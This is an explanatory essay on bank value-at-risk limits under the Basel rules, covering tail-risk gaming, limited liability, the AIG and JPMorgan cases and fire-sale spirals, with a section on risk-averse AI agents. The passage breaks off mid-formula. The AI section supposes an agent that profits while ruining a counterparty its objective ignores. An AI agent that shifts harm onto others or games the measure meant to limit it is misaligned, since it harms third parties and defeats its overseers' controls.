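# Bank value-at-risk limits, systemic risk and what they suggest about risk-averse AI agents

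## What value-at-risk is and how the Basel rules used it

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio will not exceed over a set period with a set probability, such as 99%. Large banks adopted it in the 1990s to control what their traders could lose. From the end of 1997, the Basel rules, an international agreement among bank supervisors, tied part of those banks' capital to it. Supervisors wanted to make both the banks and the banking system safer, but some economists expected worse results. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, concluded that using VaR in regulation may in some cases raise both a single bank's risk and systemic risk, the risk that a whole system, and not only one member, stops working. The dispute raises the general question of whether an actor that carefully limits its own risk can make everyone else less safe. There are some thirty years of evidence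 on this question for banks, but much less for AI agents that developers build to be risk-averse.

### Capital, leverage and the measurement of loss

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold its assets at their stated value and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital first. Leverage is assets divided by capital, so a bank with $100m of assets and $8m of capital has leverage of 12.5, and an 8% fall in its assets' value leaves the owners with nothing. Any further loss falls on lenders, depositors or the public. Capital is costly to the owners and they would often prefer to hold less of it, so supervisors set a minimum. The 1988 Capital Accord set it at 8% of assets, after weighting each asset for its risk.

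*Value at Risk (A)* (Glasserman, 1999) defines value-at-risk (VaR) as a percentile of the distribution of a portfolio's profits and losses over a chosen horizon. If a portfolio has a 95% one-day VaR of $100m, there is a 5% chance that it will lose more than $100m over the next day. VaR is therefore a loss that the portfolio is expected to exceed occasionally, not the most it could lose. The user picks the horizon and the probability. Chase, in its 1998 annual report, used one day and a chance of 1 in 100. Goldman Sachs used one day and a loss it expected to exceed once a year, which its analysts described as a regular event with which the firm should be comfortable.

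VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond its threshold could be. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of an asset with a VaR of $1m, whose largest possible loss could be $1.1m or $100m without changing the VaR. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes, accounts for the size of those losses. Machine-learning papers call it conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.

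For example, a $100m portfolio might have daily returns that follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a volatility (standard deviation) of 1%, or $1m.

- In a normal distribution the 99th percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, so the one-day 99% VaR is $2.33m.
- If each day's return is independent of the last, risk grows with the square root of time. The ten-day VaR is $2.33m × √10, or about $7.4m.
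- The Basel rules multiplied this figure by at least 3, which gives a capital charge of about $22.1m.

The expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst 1% of days, is about $2.67m, only slightly more than the VaR. The two are close because extreme losses are very rare in a normal distribution. The gap can be much wider with real market returns.

### From J.P. Morgan's risk report to the 1996 Amendment

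J.P. Morgan did more than any other firm to spread the method. Its chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, had asked for a daily report that measured and explained the firm's risks, and in October 1994 the bank published its risk measurement methodology under the name RiskMetrics. According to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and free data on volatilities and correlations for roughly twenty markets. There was little standardisation at the time, and the model became the benchmark, helped by its simplicity. J.P. Morgan assumed normally distributed returns, so a user only had to multiply the portfolio's standard deviation by a constant, 1.65 for a 95% VaR. The assumption was tolerable for shares and currencies but poor for options, whose returns are often heavily skewed. Glasserman notes that the bank had warned from the outset against using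 the system on portfolios with options.

Supervisors were meanwhile writing rules for the same risks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together supervisors and central banks from the main financial centres, proposed a standard formula for market risk in April 1993. Market risk is the risk of losses from movements in market prices. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and in January 1996 the Committee agreed. The Basel Committee's *Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) kept a standardised method for banks without an approved model and set minimum standards for the rest. A bank with a model had to compute VaR every day, at 99% confidence, for a ten-day movement in prices, from at least one year of past data. It could work out a one-day figure and scale it up by the square root of time, as in the example. Its capital charge on any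 day was then:

charge = the higher of (a) yesterday's VaR and (b) the multiplier × the average daily VaR of the past sixty business days

The multiplier was at least 3, so part (b) almost always determined the charge. Part (a) did so only if the previous day's VaR was more than three times the recent average. The averaging also made the charge slow to respond to changes in volatility. If volatility in the example doubles overnight and stays there, the charge rises from $22.1m to only about $22.5m the next day and takes sixty business days to reach $44.2m.

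Many banks complained that a multiplier of 3 was too high, and some said their models were precise enough to need none. In response, the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) lists the models' weaknesses. Market prices have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves are more common than a normal distribution implies. Volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. Models use end-of-day positions, so they miss what happens during the day, and they cannot adequately capture exceptional events. A multiplier was also needed because a bank whose required capital only equalled its ten-day VaR would expect to lose more than that about once every four years. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* warned that this could be highly unstable, particularly if banks with similar strategies suffered such losses together. Three times the VaR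 is about seven standard deviations of ten-day returns. A loss that large would practically never occur if returns were normal, so the multiplier implies that the normal model should not be relied on.

The requirement is formally a capital charge rather than a ceiling on risk. The Committee preferred capital requirements to position limits as its common tool and left absolute ceilings to national supervisors. In practice the charge works as a risk limit, meaning a ceiling on measured risk, because a bank has a limited amount of capital on any given day and had to meet the requirement at the close of every business day. A bank with $22.1m of capital available for the example portfolio can run an average ten-day VaR of at most about $7.4m. The Committee also required banks to relate their traders' limits to the same model, so the constraint applied to trading desks as well as to the bank as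 a whole.

Banks had to cover about 28.5% of that $22.1m charge, or some $6.3m, with shareholders' equity and retained earnings. Where national supervisors allowed it, banks could meet a large part of the charge with subordinated debt, which ranks behind a bank's other borrowings.

### Backtesting

A bank whose own model determines its capital requirement has a reason to build a model that understates risk. To counter this, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) compares past VaR figures with the bank's subsequent gains and losses. The bank counts its exceptions, the days in the last 250 on which it lost more than its one-day VaR. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three. Five to nine exceptions put the bank in a yellow zone and ten or more in a red zone, and each step adds to the multiplier.

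| Exceptions in 250 trading days | Zone | Added to the multiplier | Charge on the $100m portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 | $22.1m |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | $25.1m |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | $25.8m |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | $26.9m |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | $27.6m |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | $28.4m |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | $29.5m |

The additions to the multiplier are meant to bring a weak model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the model covers only 98% of outcomes. Under a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, so raising a multiplier of 3 in that proportion adds about 0.40.

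The Committee acknowledged that the test was imprecise. It calculated that an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions through bad luck, while a model that covers only 98% of outcomes has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. Supervisors therefore kept some discretion in the yellow zone, where a bank could avoid the increase by showing that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic except in the most extraordinary circumstances.

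### Market risk and credit risk

The Basel rules treated market risk and credit risk separately, though discussions of "Basel" often conflate the two sets of rules. The 1996 Amendment covered market risk on debt and equity positions in a bank's trading book (positions held for short-term resale, and their hedges) and on foreign exchange and commodity positions throughout the bank. Ordinary loans stayed under the 1988 rules for credit risk, the risk that a borrower does not pay. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency explained in a bulletin (OCC, 1996) that trading-account debt and equity would move from the older capital calculation to the new one. To add market risk to credit risk, banks multiplied the market-risk charge by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%, and counted the result as if it were risk-weighted assets. The example portfolio would count as about $276m.

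Basel II, the Basel Committee's framework of June 2004, extended the use of banks' own estimates to credit risk, through internal ratings of borrowers, and to operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, people and systems. In September 2006, US agencies were still consulting on their version in the Federal Register. The market-risk rule changed much less. In *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009), the Committee wrote that the framework in force was based on the 1996 Amendment, and that its failure to capture some key risks had been a main factor in the trading-book losses and the build-up of leverage since mid-2007.

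The best-known criticisms of VaR regulation, from 2001 and 2003, were responses to the Basel II drafts, and parts of them concern credit ratings and operational risk. But their argument about traders who sell because they have reached a VaR limit applies to the 1996 rule as it stood.

### Safe banks and a safe system

The case for VaR was strong compared with the older rules, which gave each type of asset a fixed percentage, perhaps 2% for some loans and 8% for others, and added up the results. That sum doesn't account for diversification or changing markets. Glasserman points out that VaR reflects both, means the same thing for an option as for a bond, and gives a bank one figure for a portfolio of very different instruments. Suppose the $100m in the example consists of two uncorrelated $50m positions, each with a daily volatility of 1%. The portfolio's standard deviation falls from $1m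 to about $0.71m, and the capital charge falls from $22.1m to about $15.6m. The charge would rise if the bank moved into more volatile assets. Even Daníelsson (2003), in the hostile paper *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation*, grants that the idea is very appealing on its face and that some banks had used such models successfully internally.

A bank's VaR model leaves out everyone else in the market. The Committee gave its aim as the soundness and stability of the international banking system, yet every figure in its formula comes from the positions of one bank. The rule assumes that the system will be safe if each bank holds enough capital against its own losses. Regulation aimed at the safety of each firm is called microprudential, and regulation aimed at the safety of the system is called macroprudential. Crockett (2000), in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions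 of financial stability*, presented this distinction to an audience of the world's bank supervisors when he was head of the Bank for International Settlements. His successor, Knight (2006), in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, still treated the microprudential view as the more traditional one. Daníelsson classes risk-based regulation as macroprudential, which fits the stated aim of the 1996 rule, but the rule's formula was microprudential.

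The premise is reasonable as long as losses reach banks from outside and one bank's response does not add to another's losses. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that this does not hold in a crisis. A bank that sells into a falling market pushes the price down further for every other holder, but ignores that cost, which economists call an externality, when it decides to sell. Selling can reduce the bank's own loss, which enters its VaR, while increasing the losses of others. Borio, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that the whole system is safe because each bank is. Daníelsson and colleagues support regulating banks because of this externality, but want regulation that addresses it.

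### Risk-averse AI agents

A risk-averse AI agent is a system that acts towards a goal and whose objective gives extra weight to bad or uncertain outcomes in its own return or resources. Developers can build one in several ways. They can train the agent to maximise its average return over the worst 5% of runs (its expected shortfall), so that it gives up some gain on a typical run to do better on the bad ones. They can have it maximise its average return while keeping the probability or expected size of a large loss below a ceiling, which is the method most similar to a VaR limit. Or they can give it a concave utility function, in which each further unit of resources is worth less than the one before. For example, an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth is indifferent between keeping what it has and an even chance of doubling or halving it, although the gamble would raise its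 wealth by 25% on average.

Each of these designs calculates risk from a quantity that somebody has defined, such as profit, reward or budget. Suppose an agent trades for a firm and its return is the firm's profit. A run in which it makes a modest gain and ruins a counterparty counts as a good run, and it will not appear among the worst 5% however large the harm. Making the agent more risk-averse does not help, because that only gives more weight to outcomes already defined as bad. If the developer subtracts the counterparty's loss from the agent's return, the agent will be cautious about that loss too. A bank's VaR is limited in the same way. It covers price movements in the positions the bank holds, so another bank's loss counts only if it affects those prices.

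## How a limit on one bank's measured loss can move extreme losses out of its sight

A bank can meet a VaR limit by taking less risk, or by keeping the risk and rearranging it so that less of it appears in the VaR figure. Some losses then move beyond the 99% threshold, where they are rarer and larger but still belong to the bank. Others move to another party, such as a lender, an insurer or the taxpayer. The bank's objective and its limit count only the bank's own loss, so they leave out these outside losses.

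The two movements often happen together, because a loss far beyond the threshold may also be more than the bank can pay. But they are different problems, because a measure that accounts for the size of extreme losses would count those beyond the threshold but not those the bank had passed to someone else.

### Losses beyond the threshold

Other investors will pay somebody to bear the risk of a rare disaster. A trader who wants to earn as much as possible under a VaR limit therefore has a reason to choose an asset that could lose $100m over one with the same VaR that could lose only $1.1m. Daníelsson and colleagues thought recent history had shown that such rare, large losses were a real threat to banks.

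Daníelsson also described a trade that lowers a bank's VaR while making its worst losses larger. It uses put options, which pay the holder when a price falls below an agreed level. The $100m portfolio from the earlier example has a daily volatility of $1m and a one-day 99% VaR of $2.33m. Suppose the bank wants to report a VaR of $1.5m.

- The bank buys a put that covers any loss on the portfolio above $1.5m. If options cost their average payout, this one costs about $29,000.
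- To raise the money, the bank sells puts that pay the buyers for any loss above $2.4m, just beyond the old VaR. Each brings in only about $2,700, because it rarely pays out, so the bank has to sell eleven.

Days with losses below $1.5m are unaffected. If the portfolio loses between $1.5m and $2.4m, the bank loses exactly $1.5m. Above $2.4m, the bank loses eleven dollars for each further dollar the portfolio loses.

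| Loss on the portfolio in one day | Chance of a loss at least this large | Bank's loss after the option trade |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0m | 15.9% | $1.0m |
| $2.0m | 2.3% | $1.5m |
| $2.33m | 1% | $1.5m |
| $3.0m | 0.13% | $8.1m |
| $4.0m | 0.003% | $19.1m |

The VaR falls to $1.5m as intended, but the expected shortfall rises from $2.67m to about $4.5m. Backtesting is unlikely to expose the trade, because the bank's losses should exceed the new VaR no more often than an accurate model would predict, and the test doesn't measure the size of those losses.

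Daníelsson's sketch combines the purchased put with a written call option, which would not have the effect he describes. The bank can get that effect by buying puts and selling a larger number with a lower strike. In an earlier version of the paper, Daníelsson conceded that the example was stylised because it assumes the bank knows how its extreme losses are distributed, which it probably does not. He added that a trade that works without this knowledge would not be hard to design. For instance, a bank that is unsure where its 1% point lies could sell puts with an even lower strike, and sell more of them.

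VaR can also penalise diversification for the same reason. In an example that Daníelsson credits to Marco Avellaneda, a $100 bond pays a $2 coupon with 99% probability and otherwise loses its whole value. One investor puts $10,000 into bonds from 100 issuers that default independently, and another puts the same amount into the bonds of a single issuer.

The second investor has a 1% chance of losing everything, but this loss lies beyond the 95% threshold, so the VaR calculation shows a gain of $200. The diversified investor has practically no chance of losing everything but will often suffer a few defaults. Three defaults cost $106 after coupons. This is the diversified portfolio's 95% VaR, so VaR ranks the safer portfolio as riskier.

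This matters for a bank that controls risk by giving each trading desk its own limit. If 100 desks each hold one of these bonds, every desk reports a VaR below zero, but the bank as a whole has a VaR of $106. As Daníelsson and colleagues warn, adding up the VaRs of the parts then no longer gives an upper bound on the VaR of the whole.

The problem does not arise with normal distributions or others of the same general shape, called elliptical distributions. It is worst for loans, options and other positions whose losses are rare and large. Daníelsson himself doubts that it is a serious flaw. He cites work finding that VaR and expected shortfall rank risky projects in the same order far enough into the tail, though he leaves open whether the 99% level is far enough.

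### An investor who optimises under a VaR limit

The option trade is a deliberate attempt to manipulate the figure. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, showed that a VaR limit could deepen the tail even when nobody is trying to evade it. They modelled a risk-averse investor who can trade continuously and can insure against any outcome at a market price. The investor maximises the expected utility of wealth at a fixed future date, subject to one constraint:

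probability that final wealth is at or above a floor ≥ 1 − α

There is no limit if α is 1, while an α of 0 requires wealth to stay above the floor in every outcome, which economists call portfolio insurance. A 99% VaR limit sets α at 1%, so the investor may finish below the floor in 1% of outcomes and has to choose which ones.

The constraint limits only the total probability of the outcomes left uninsured, but some outcomes cost more to insure against than others. A dollar that arrives in a crash costs more, per unit of probability, than a dollar that arrives in a boom. The cheapest way to comply is therefore to insure against moderately bad outcomes and leave the worst 1% uninsured. All investors who face the same prices and the same α, and whose limits bind, leave the same outcomes uninsured, regardless of their wealth or taste for risk.

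The investor pays for this insurance with lower wealth in both the good outcomes and the worst ones. In one of Basak and Shapiro's cases, the investor has logarithmic utility, a horizon of one year and a floor of 90% of starting wealth. Without a limit, this investor would borrow to hold shares worth 1.6 times their wealth. Their formula implies that the unconstrained investor would have about 45% of starting wealth at the edge of the worst 1% of outcomes. The investor with the VaR limit has 90% just above that edge and about 40% just below it.

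As the market starts to fall, the investor sells shares to protect the floor. If the fall continues towards the worst outcomes, the investor buys again and may hold considerably more shares than someone with no limit, because a recovery would bring wealth back up to the floor and the investor has already chosen not to insure against a further fall. When Basak and Shapiro put such investors into a model of the whole market, share prices became more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones.

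They compared the VaR limit with a limit on expected loss, which caps the present value of all shortfalls below the floor. Each extra dollar of loss below the floor uses up some of this limit, even in the worst outcomes. The investor still leaves those outcomes partly uninsured, because insuring them is expensive, but finishes with more wealth in them than an unconstrained investor. The investor also never puts a larger share of wealth into the stock market than an unconstrained investor does.

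The size of the difference depends heavily on the assumptions. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon, an α of 5% and an expected-loss cap of 1% of wealth, losses in the worst outcomes were almost twice as large under the VaR limit as under the expected-loss limit. They were sixteen times as large for a less risk-averse investor with a tighter cap and a one-year horizon, and barely different for a more risk-averse investor over three months. Compared with no limit at all, the VaR limit made these losses only 1% to 10% larger in the cases Basak and Shapiro tabulated. Their result is therefore a stronger argument for a better limit than for the claim that VaR limits do great damage.

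### When the limit applies at every moment

Basak and Shapiro's investor faces a test on wealth at the end of a period and can trade freely until then. In *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, Cuoco, He and Issaenko (2001) argued that firms instead recalculate VaR as prices and positions change. In their model of this practice, a trader under a VaR limit always took less risk than an unconstrained trader and was less likely to suffer an extreme loss. They called the earlier conclusions incorrect, but in the later published version they wrote more mildly that the earlier concerns do not apply if firms re-evaluate the limit in this way. They also found that, in their setting, any limit on tail conditional expectation (a close relative of expected shortfall) has an equivalent VaR limit, so the choice between the two measures makes no difference there.

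A continuous limit caps the size of the position. The risk manager does not know what the trader will do next, so the VaR calculation assumes that the current position stays in place for a short period. At the 1% daily volatility of the earlier example, a one-day VaR limit of $2.33m lets the trader hold at most $100m of shares. The trader cannot exceed that amount as the market falls, so the heavy buying in Basak and Shapiro's model becomes impossible.

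The main difference between the two models is whether the limit applies to the position the trader holds now or only to wealth at the end of a period of free trading. The number of tests does not explain the difference, since Basak and Shapiro mention that they also applied their constraint repeatedly and that the solution kept the same structure. The 1996 rule, with its daily VaR figure, is closer to the model of Cuoco and colleagues, which limits the current position.

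Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) also found that the original result weakens when prices can jump as well as move smoothly. An investor under a VaR limit then moves towards full portfolio insurance, and the problem of larger losses in the worst outcomes becomes less severe.

The reply seems right for a risk-averse trader who holds only shares and bonds, and a daily VaR limit should make that trader's extreme losses smaller. But banks also trade options, and neither their traders nor their owners bear all of an extreme loss.

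### Limited liability and losses that fall on others

A bank's shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. If a bank has $8m of capital, a loss of $8m and a loss of $50m cost its owners the same. Holders of subordinated debt bear the next part of the loss, followed by other bondholders and uninsured depositors. A deposit insurance fund repays the insured depositors, and if the government rescues the bank, taxpayers may cover some or all of what remains. Firms that have sold insurance on the bank's assets pay when those assets default, whether or not the bank fails.

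Suppose this bank sells protection against a rare disaster, which gives it a 99.5% chance of earning $0.2m and a 0.5% chance of losing $50m.

- Taking everyone together, the position loses about $51,000 on average.
- The owners gain about $159,000 on average, because they lose only $8m in the disaster.
- Creditors, the deposit insurer and taxpayers lose about $210,000 on average, because the other $42m falls on them.

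The position adds nothing to the bank's 99% VaR because the chance of a loss is below 1%. The owners accept the possible loss because most of it would fall on others. Lenders who understood the position would demand a higher interest rate, which would remove some of the owners' gain. But insured depositors have little reason to investigate, and a lender who relied on the bank's published VaR would see nothing unusual.

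The expected shortfall of this position would be about $25m. But the bank could make the disaster a hundred times rarer, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing the $50m, and the protection would then add only about $0.25m to the expected shortfall. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, proved a general version of this idea. Their trader is cautious about gains but increasingly indifferent to further losses once losses are large. Psychologists have observed such preferences in individuals, but Armstrong and Brigo point out that they can also be rational. A trader who brings down a bank loses only a job and perhaps a reputation, and limited liability similarly caps what a company's shareholders can lose.

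They found that a VaR or expected-shortfall limit does not reduce the best result such a trader can achieve. The trader sells promises to pay only in the very worst outcomes. As those outcomes become rarer and more severe, buyers pay more for each dollar of expected payout, and in standard market models that price has no ceiling. The trader can therefore raise as much money as needed while keeping the average loss in the tail within the limit. The promised payments may be enormous, but the trader will never have to bear them in full. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) extends the argument to a wider family of measures. Its worst case is a trader who has limited liability but is otherwise neutral towards risk.

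This proof, like Basak and Shapiro's, assumes that the limit is checked only once, at the end. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) therefore gives the same kind of trader a limit that applies at every moment. If the trader can hold only shares and cash, a strict enough limit works because it caps the position. The trader still gambles by taking the largest position allowed whenever the portfolio is in loss, but the cap keeps the gamble small. How strict the limit must be depends on how attractive the shares are. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a risk-averse manager gained from a tight expected-shortfall limit on the trader, but would have been better off with no trading once the limit rose above about 130% of the starting capital.

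Options make the limit ineffective again. A trader who used shares to reproduce a large bet on extreme outcomes would have to build up a huge holding as the market collapsed, which the cap forbids. A trader who can trade the option itself needs only a payoff that satisfies the risk measure today. If the market moves and the position approaches the limit, the trader replaces it with one well within the limit. Whether the reply to Basak and Shapiro holds therefore depends on how often the firm checks the limit, who bears the loss and what the trader can buy.

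| Model | Who bears extreme losses | When the limit applies | Instruments | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and Shapiro | The investor | On final wealth | Any | Worst losses become larger |
| Cuoco and colleagues | The trader | At every moment | Shares and cash | Extreme losses become less likely |
| Armstrong and Brigo | Mostly others | On final wealth | Any | None on what the trader can achieve |
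| Armstrong and colleagues | Mostly others | At every moment | Shares and cash | Restrains the trader if strict enough |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Mostly others | At every moment | Options as well | None on what the trader can achieve |

These are mathematical results about ideal traders in ideal markets. In practice, no one will buy unlimited protection from a bank that obviously could not pay, and risk managers look at more than one number. The models show which loopholes a limit leaves open, but not how many banks used them.

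### Capital relief from AIG

AIG, an American insurance group, is the best-known case of a firm to which banks passed risk to satisfy a capital rule. The rule was the 1988 one on credit risk, which did not use VaR. It required a bank that lent $100 to a company to hold $8 of capital. If a bank from another developed country guaranteed the loan, the loan's risk weight fell from 100% to 20% and the lender needed only $1.60. AIG sold credit default swaps, which compensate the buyer if a borrower defaults, and could provide the guarantee through a bank it owned in France.

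In its annual report for 2007, AIG reported $527bn of swaps on the safest layers of debt. It said $379bn of these gave banks, mostly in Europe, relief from capital requirements rather than protection from risk. AIG nearly failed in September 2008. The Federal Reserve lent it $85bn, and total public commitments later reached about $182bn. The government eventually made a profit, but taxpayers carried the risk until then.

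Most of the damage to AIG came from its securities-lending business and its swaps on mortgage-linked securities, a much smaller book than its capital-relief swaps. The capital-relief swaps did not cause AIG's collapse, but they let banks replace capital with AIG's promise to cover losses, under a rule that depended little on whether AIG could keep that promise. If AIG had failed, the banks would have needed the missing capital in the middle of a crisis.

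Banks also kept much of the risk that they appeared to move off their books. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, in *Securitization without risk transfer* (2013), studied conduits, which are legal entities that banks set up to hold loans and securities and that borrow by issuing short-term commercial paper. Banks had placed about $1.3 trillion of assets in them and had promised to fund the conduits if investors stopped buying the paper. They worded these promises as support for liquidity rather than for credit, which cut the capital requirement to a small fraction of the normal one. When investors withdrew in August 2007, the banks had to honour the promises, so almost all the investors got their money back and the banks bore the losses.

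These risks had left the capital calculation but stayed with the bank, and they had not moved beyond a VaR threshold. Others bore losses only where a bank was too weak to absorb them. Securitisation alone therefore does not show that somebody else will bear the loss.

### JPMorgan's new model

A bank can also reduce its VaR by changing the model instead of its positions. In January 2012 the chief investment office of JPMorgan Chase exceeded its VaR limit of $95m, largely because of a portfolio of credit derivatives. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, after staff had pressed for quick approval. According to the 2013 report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the switch cut the office's VaR overnight from $132m to $66m. This ended the breach and let the traders keep adding to the portfolio, whose face value rose from $51bn to $157bn in the first three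 months of the year. The portfolio lost at least $6.2bn in 2012.

JPMorgan's own inquiry found that the new model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied data into them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility estimate. The bank returned to its old model in May and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67m to $129m.

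Under the old model, the office would have stayed above its limit, giving managers a reason to stop the buying. The model would not have shown how much the office could lose, since a one-day VaR of $132m describes an ordinary bad day and the portfolio lost money for months. JPMorgan had enough capital to absorb the loss and still reported a record profit of $21.3bn for the year, so the cost fell on its shareholders rather than its creditors or the public.

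## How shared limits turn one bank's loss into a market fall

Unlike JPMorgan in 2012, a bank with no capital to spare has to sell assets after a loss, and its sales lower the price for everyone else who holds the same assets. The bank harms those holders just by obeying its limit, even if it hides no risk and passes none on by contract. If the other holders have similar limits, they have to sell too, and prices fall again. Economists call this endogenous risk, because market participants produce or amplify it by reacting to one another. A shock from outside the market, such as news that a borrower has defaulted, is exogenous.

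### The sale spiral

Suppose a bank has capital of $10m and must hold capital at least equal to its VaR, which is 5% of its assets. It holds $200m of assets, the most it can, and finances $190m of them with debt. Then the price of its assets falls by 1%.

1. The assets are now worth $198m. The debt has not changed, so the whole loss of $2m comes out of capital, which drops by a fifth to $8m.
2. With a VaR of 5%, capital of $8m supports only $160m of assets. The bank must sell $38m.
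3. A falling market also raises measured risk. If VaR rises to 6% of assets, the bank can hold only about $133m and must sell about $65m.
4. The sales push the price down further. This causes another loss, and the bank is back at the first step.

With VaR still at 5%, the bank could avoid selling by raising $1.9m of new capital. But Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2011), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, point out that raising capital quickly is hard, especially in a crisis. The usual result is a fire sale, a forced sale that pushes down the asset's price.

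If VaR stays at 5% of assets, the VaR limit caps leverage at 20, so a leverage limit of 20 would also force the bank to sell $38m. Only the other $27m comes from the rise in measured risk. Some of the damage that critics attribute to VaR would therefore occur under any binding capital ratio. The 1996 capital charge responded slowly to a rise in VaR because it used a sixty-day average, but limits inside a bank can respond faster. Danielsson and colleagues note that banks allocate capital to their traders with formulas like VaR, so traders have to cut their positions when measured risk jumps. Lenders have a similar effect when they demand more collateral in volatile markets.

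Adding a second bank shows how the loss reaches others. Bank A and Bank B each start with $200m of assets, $10m of capital and a VaR fixed at 5% of assets. They hold the same securities, except for a $2m loan that only Bank A made. The borrower defaults and Bank A loses the whole $2m. Suppose every $10m of sales lowers the price of the securities by 0.1%. In each round, the banks sell until they meet their limits again, and the price then falls.

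| Round | Bank A sells | Bank B sells | Fall in price | Bank A's capital afterwards | Bank B's capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the default | – | – | – | $8.00m | $10.00m |
| 1 | $38.0m | 0 | 0.38% | $7.39m | $9.24m |
| 2 | $11.6m | $14.4m | 0.26% | $7.01m | $8.76m |
| 3 | $7.3m | $9.1m | 0.16% | $6.78m | $8.47m |
| 4 | $4.4m | $5.5m | 0.10% | $6.64m | $8.31m |
| All later rounds | $5.8m | $7.2m | 0.13% | $6.47m | $8.09m |

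Bank B made no bad loan but loses about $1.9m, nearly as much as Bank A lost on the default. Bank A loses another $1.5m. The two banks sell about $103m of securities because of a $2m default, and the price falls by about 1% for every other holder.

Each round of sales in this example is smaller than the last because VaR stays at 5% and the market can absorb the sales fairly well. If VaR rose to 6% after the first round, Bank B would have to sell about $45m in the second round instead of $14m. If VaR stayed at 5% but each sale moved the price 50% more, the two banks together would sell more in the second round than Bank A did in the first.

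Bank A's first sale creates an externality by lowering the price. Bank A considers the money it receives and perhaps the lower value of the securities it keeps, but not the $0.76m that the sale takes from Bank B's capital. A lower price can simply transfer money from seller to buyer, but here it also has a social cost because Bank B's limit turns a loss on paper into a forced sale. A holder without a limit could wait for the price to recover.

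Telling banks about this harm would probably not be enough. In their 2001 response to the Basel II proposals, Daníelsson and colleagues argued that banks act in their own interest and will consider the harm to others only if someone makes them pay for it. If Bank A held off selling to spare Bank B, it would breach its own limit and get nothing in return.

The spiral can start without anyone panicking or copying anyone else. Danielsson and colleagues compare it with the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge. A gust of wind moves the footbridge slightly, and the pedestrians all shift their stance at the same time to stay steady. This pushes the bridge further in the same direction, so they shift again, and the swaying continues after the wind has dropped. If they stepped independently, enough of them would almost never push together by chance, but they are all responding to the same movement.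 Falling prices coordinate banks in the same way, because every bank with a binding limit has to respond to the same fall.

### Risk-neutral banks that behave cautiously

The two-bank example assumes how far sales move the price and how far VaR rises. Danielsson and colleagues derive both from a model with a safe asset, a risky asset and two groups of investors.

The banks are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected profit. The assumption is deliberate: any caution the banks show must then come from their limit. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2012), in *Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk*, write the limit as:

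α × σ × D ≤ V

Here D is the dollar value of the banks' risky assets, σ is the volatility of those assets, V is the banks' capital and α sets how strict the limit is. The risky asset has a higher expected return than the safe one, so the banks always hold as much of it as the limit allows, which is D = V/(ασ). Their leverage is therefore 1/(ασ), which falls when volatility rises.

The value investors represent households, pension funds and mutual funds. They have no VaR limit, and they buy more as the price falls further below their valuation of the asset. Their demand is (δ/σ²)(z − ln P), where P is the price, z is the logarithm of their valuation and δ reflects the size of the group. Random changes in z are the only external shocks. In a market without banks, these shocks would produce a volatility of ησ_z, which Danielsson and colleagues set at 40% a year.

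Although the banks are indifferent to risk, they act as if they disliked it. The caution that an actor shows because a limit binds, whatever its own preferences, is part of its effective risk aversion:

effective risk aversion = own risk aversion + Lagrange multiplier on the VaR limit

The Lagrange multiplier reflects how much more profit the bank could expect if the limit were slightly looser. It is zero when the limit does not bind. In the 2012 version of the model, once the multiplier is scaled to the usual units, a risk-neutral bank's effective risk aversion equals α times the asset's Sharpe ratio, which is its expected return above the safe rate divided by its volatility. With α at 5 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, the bank behaves like an investor with a risk aversion of 2. If the Sharpe ratio doubles in a crisis, its effective risk aversion rises to 4, so banks look most cautious when the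 expected return per unit of risk is highest.

All the banks face the same Sharpe ratio, so they all become more cautious at the same time and by the same amount. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2011), in *Balance Sheet Capacity and Endogenous Risk*, found that only the banks' total capital matters for prices, not how it is divided among them. These shared changes in caution could explain news reports that "risk aversion" has risen or fallen across a whole market. A limit can tighten for thousands of people in a day, whereas it would be odd if they all became timid on the same day and bold again a few months later.

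### How the model determines volatility

Banks decide how much to hold according to the volatility they expect, and their trading then affects the volatility that occurs. The model looks for a fixed point, a level of volatility that comes about if the banks expect it. With the scaling written out, it has to satisfy:

σ = ησ_z + (1/x) × (σ + V × dσ/dV), where x = α²δ/V

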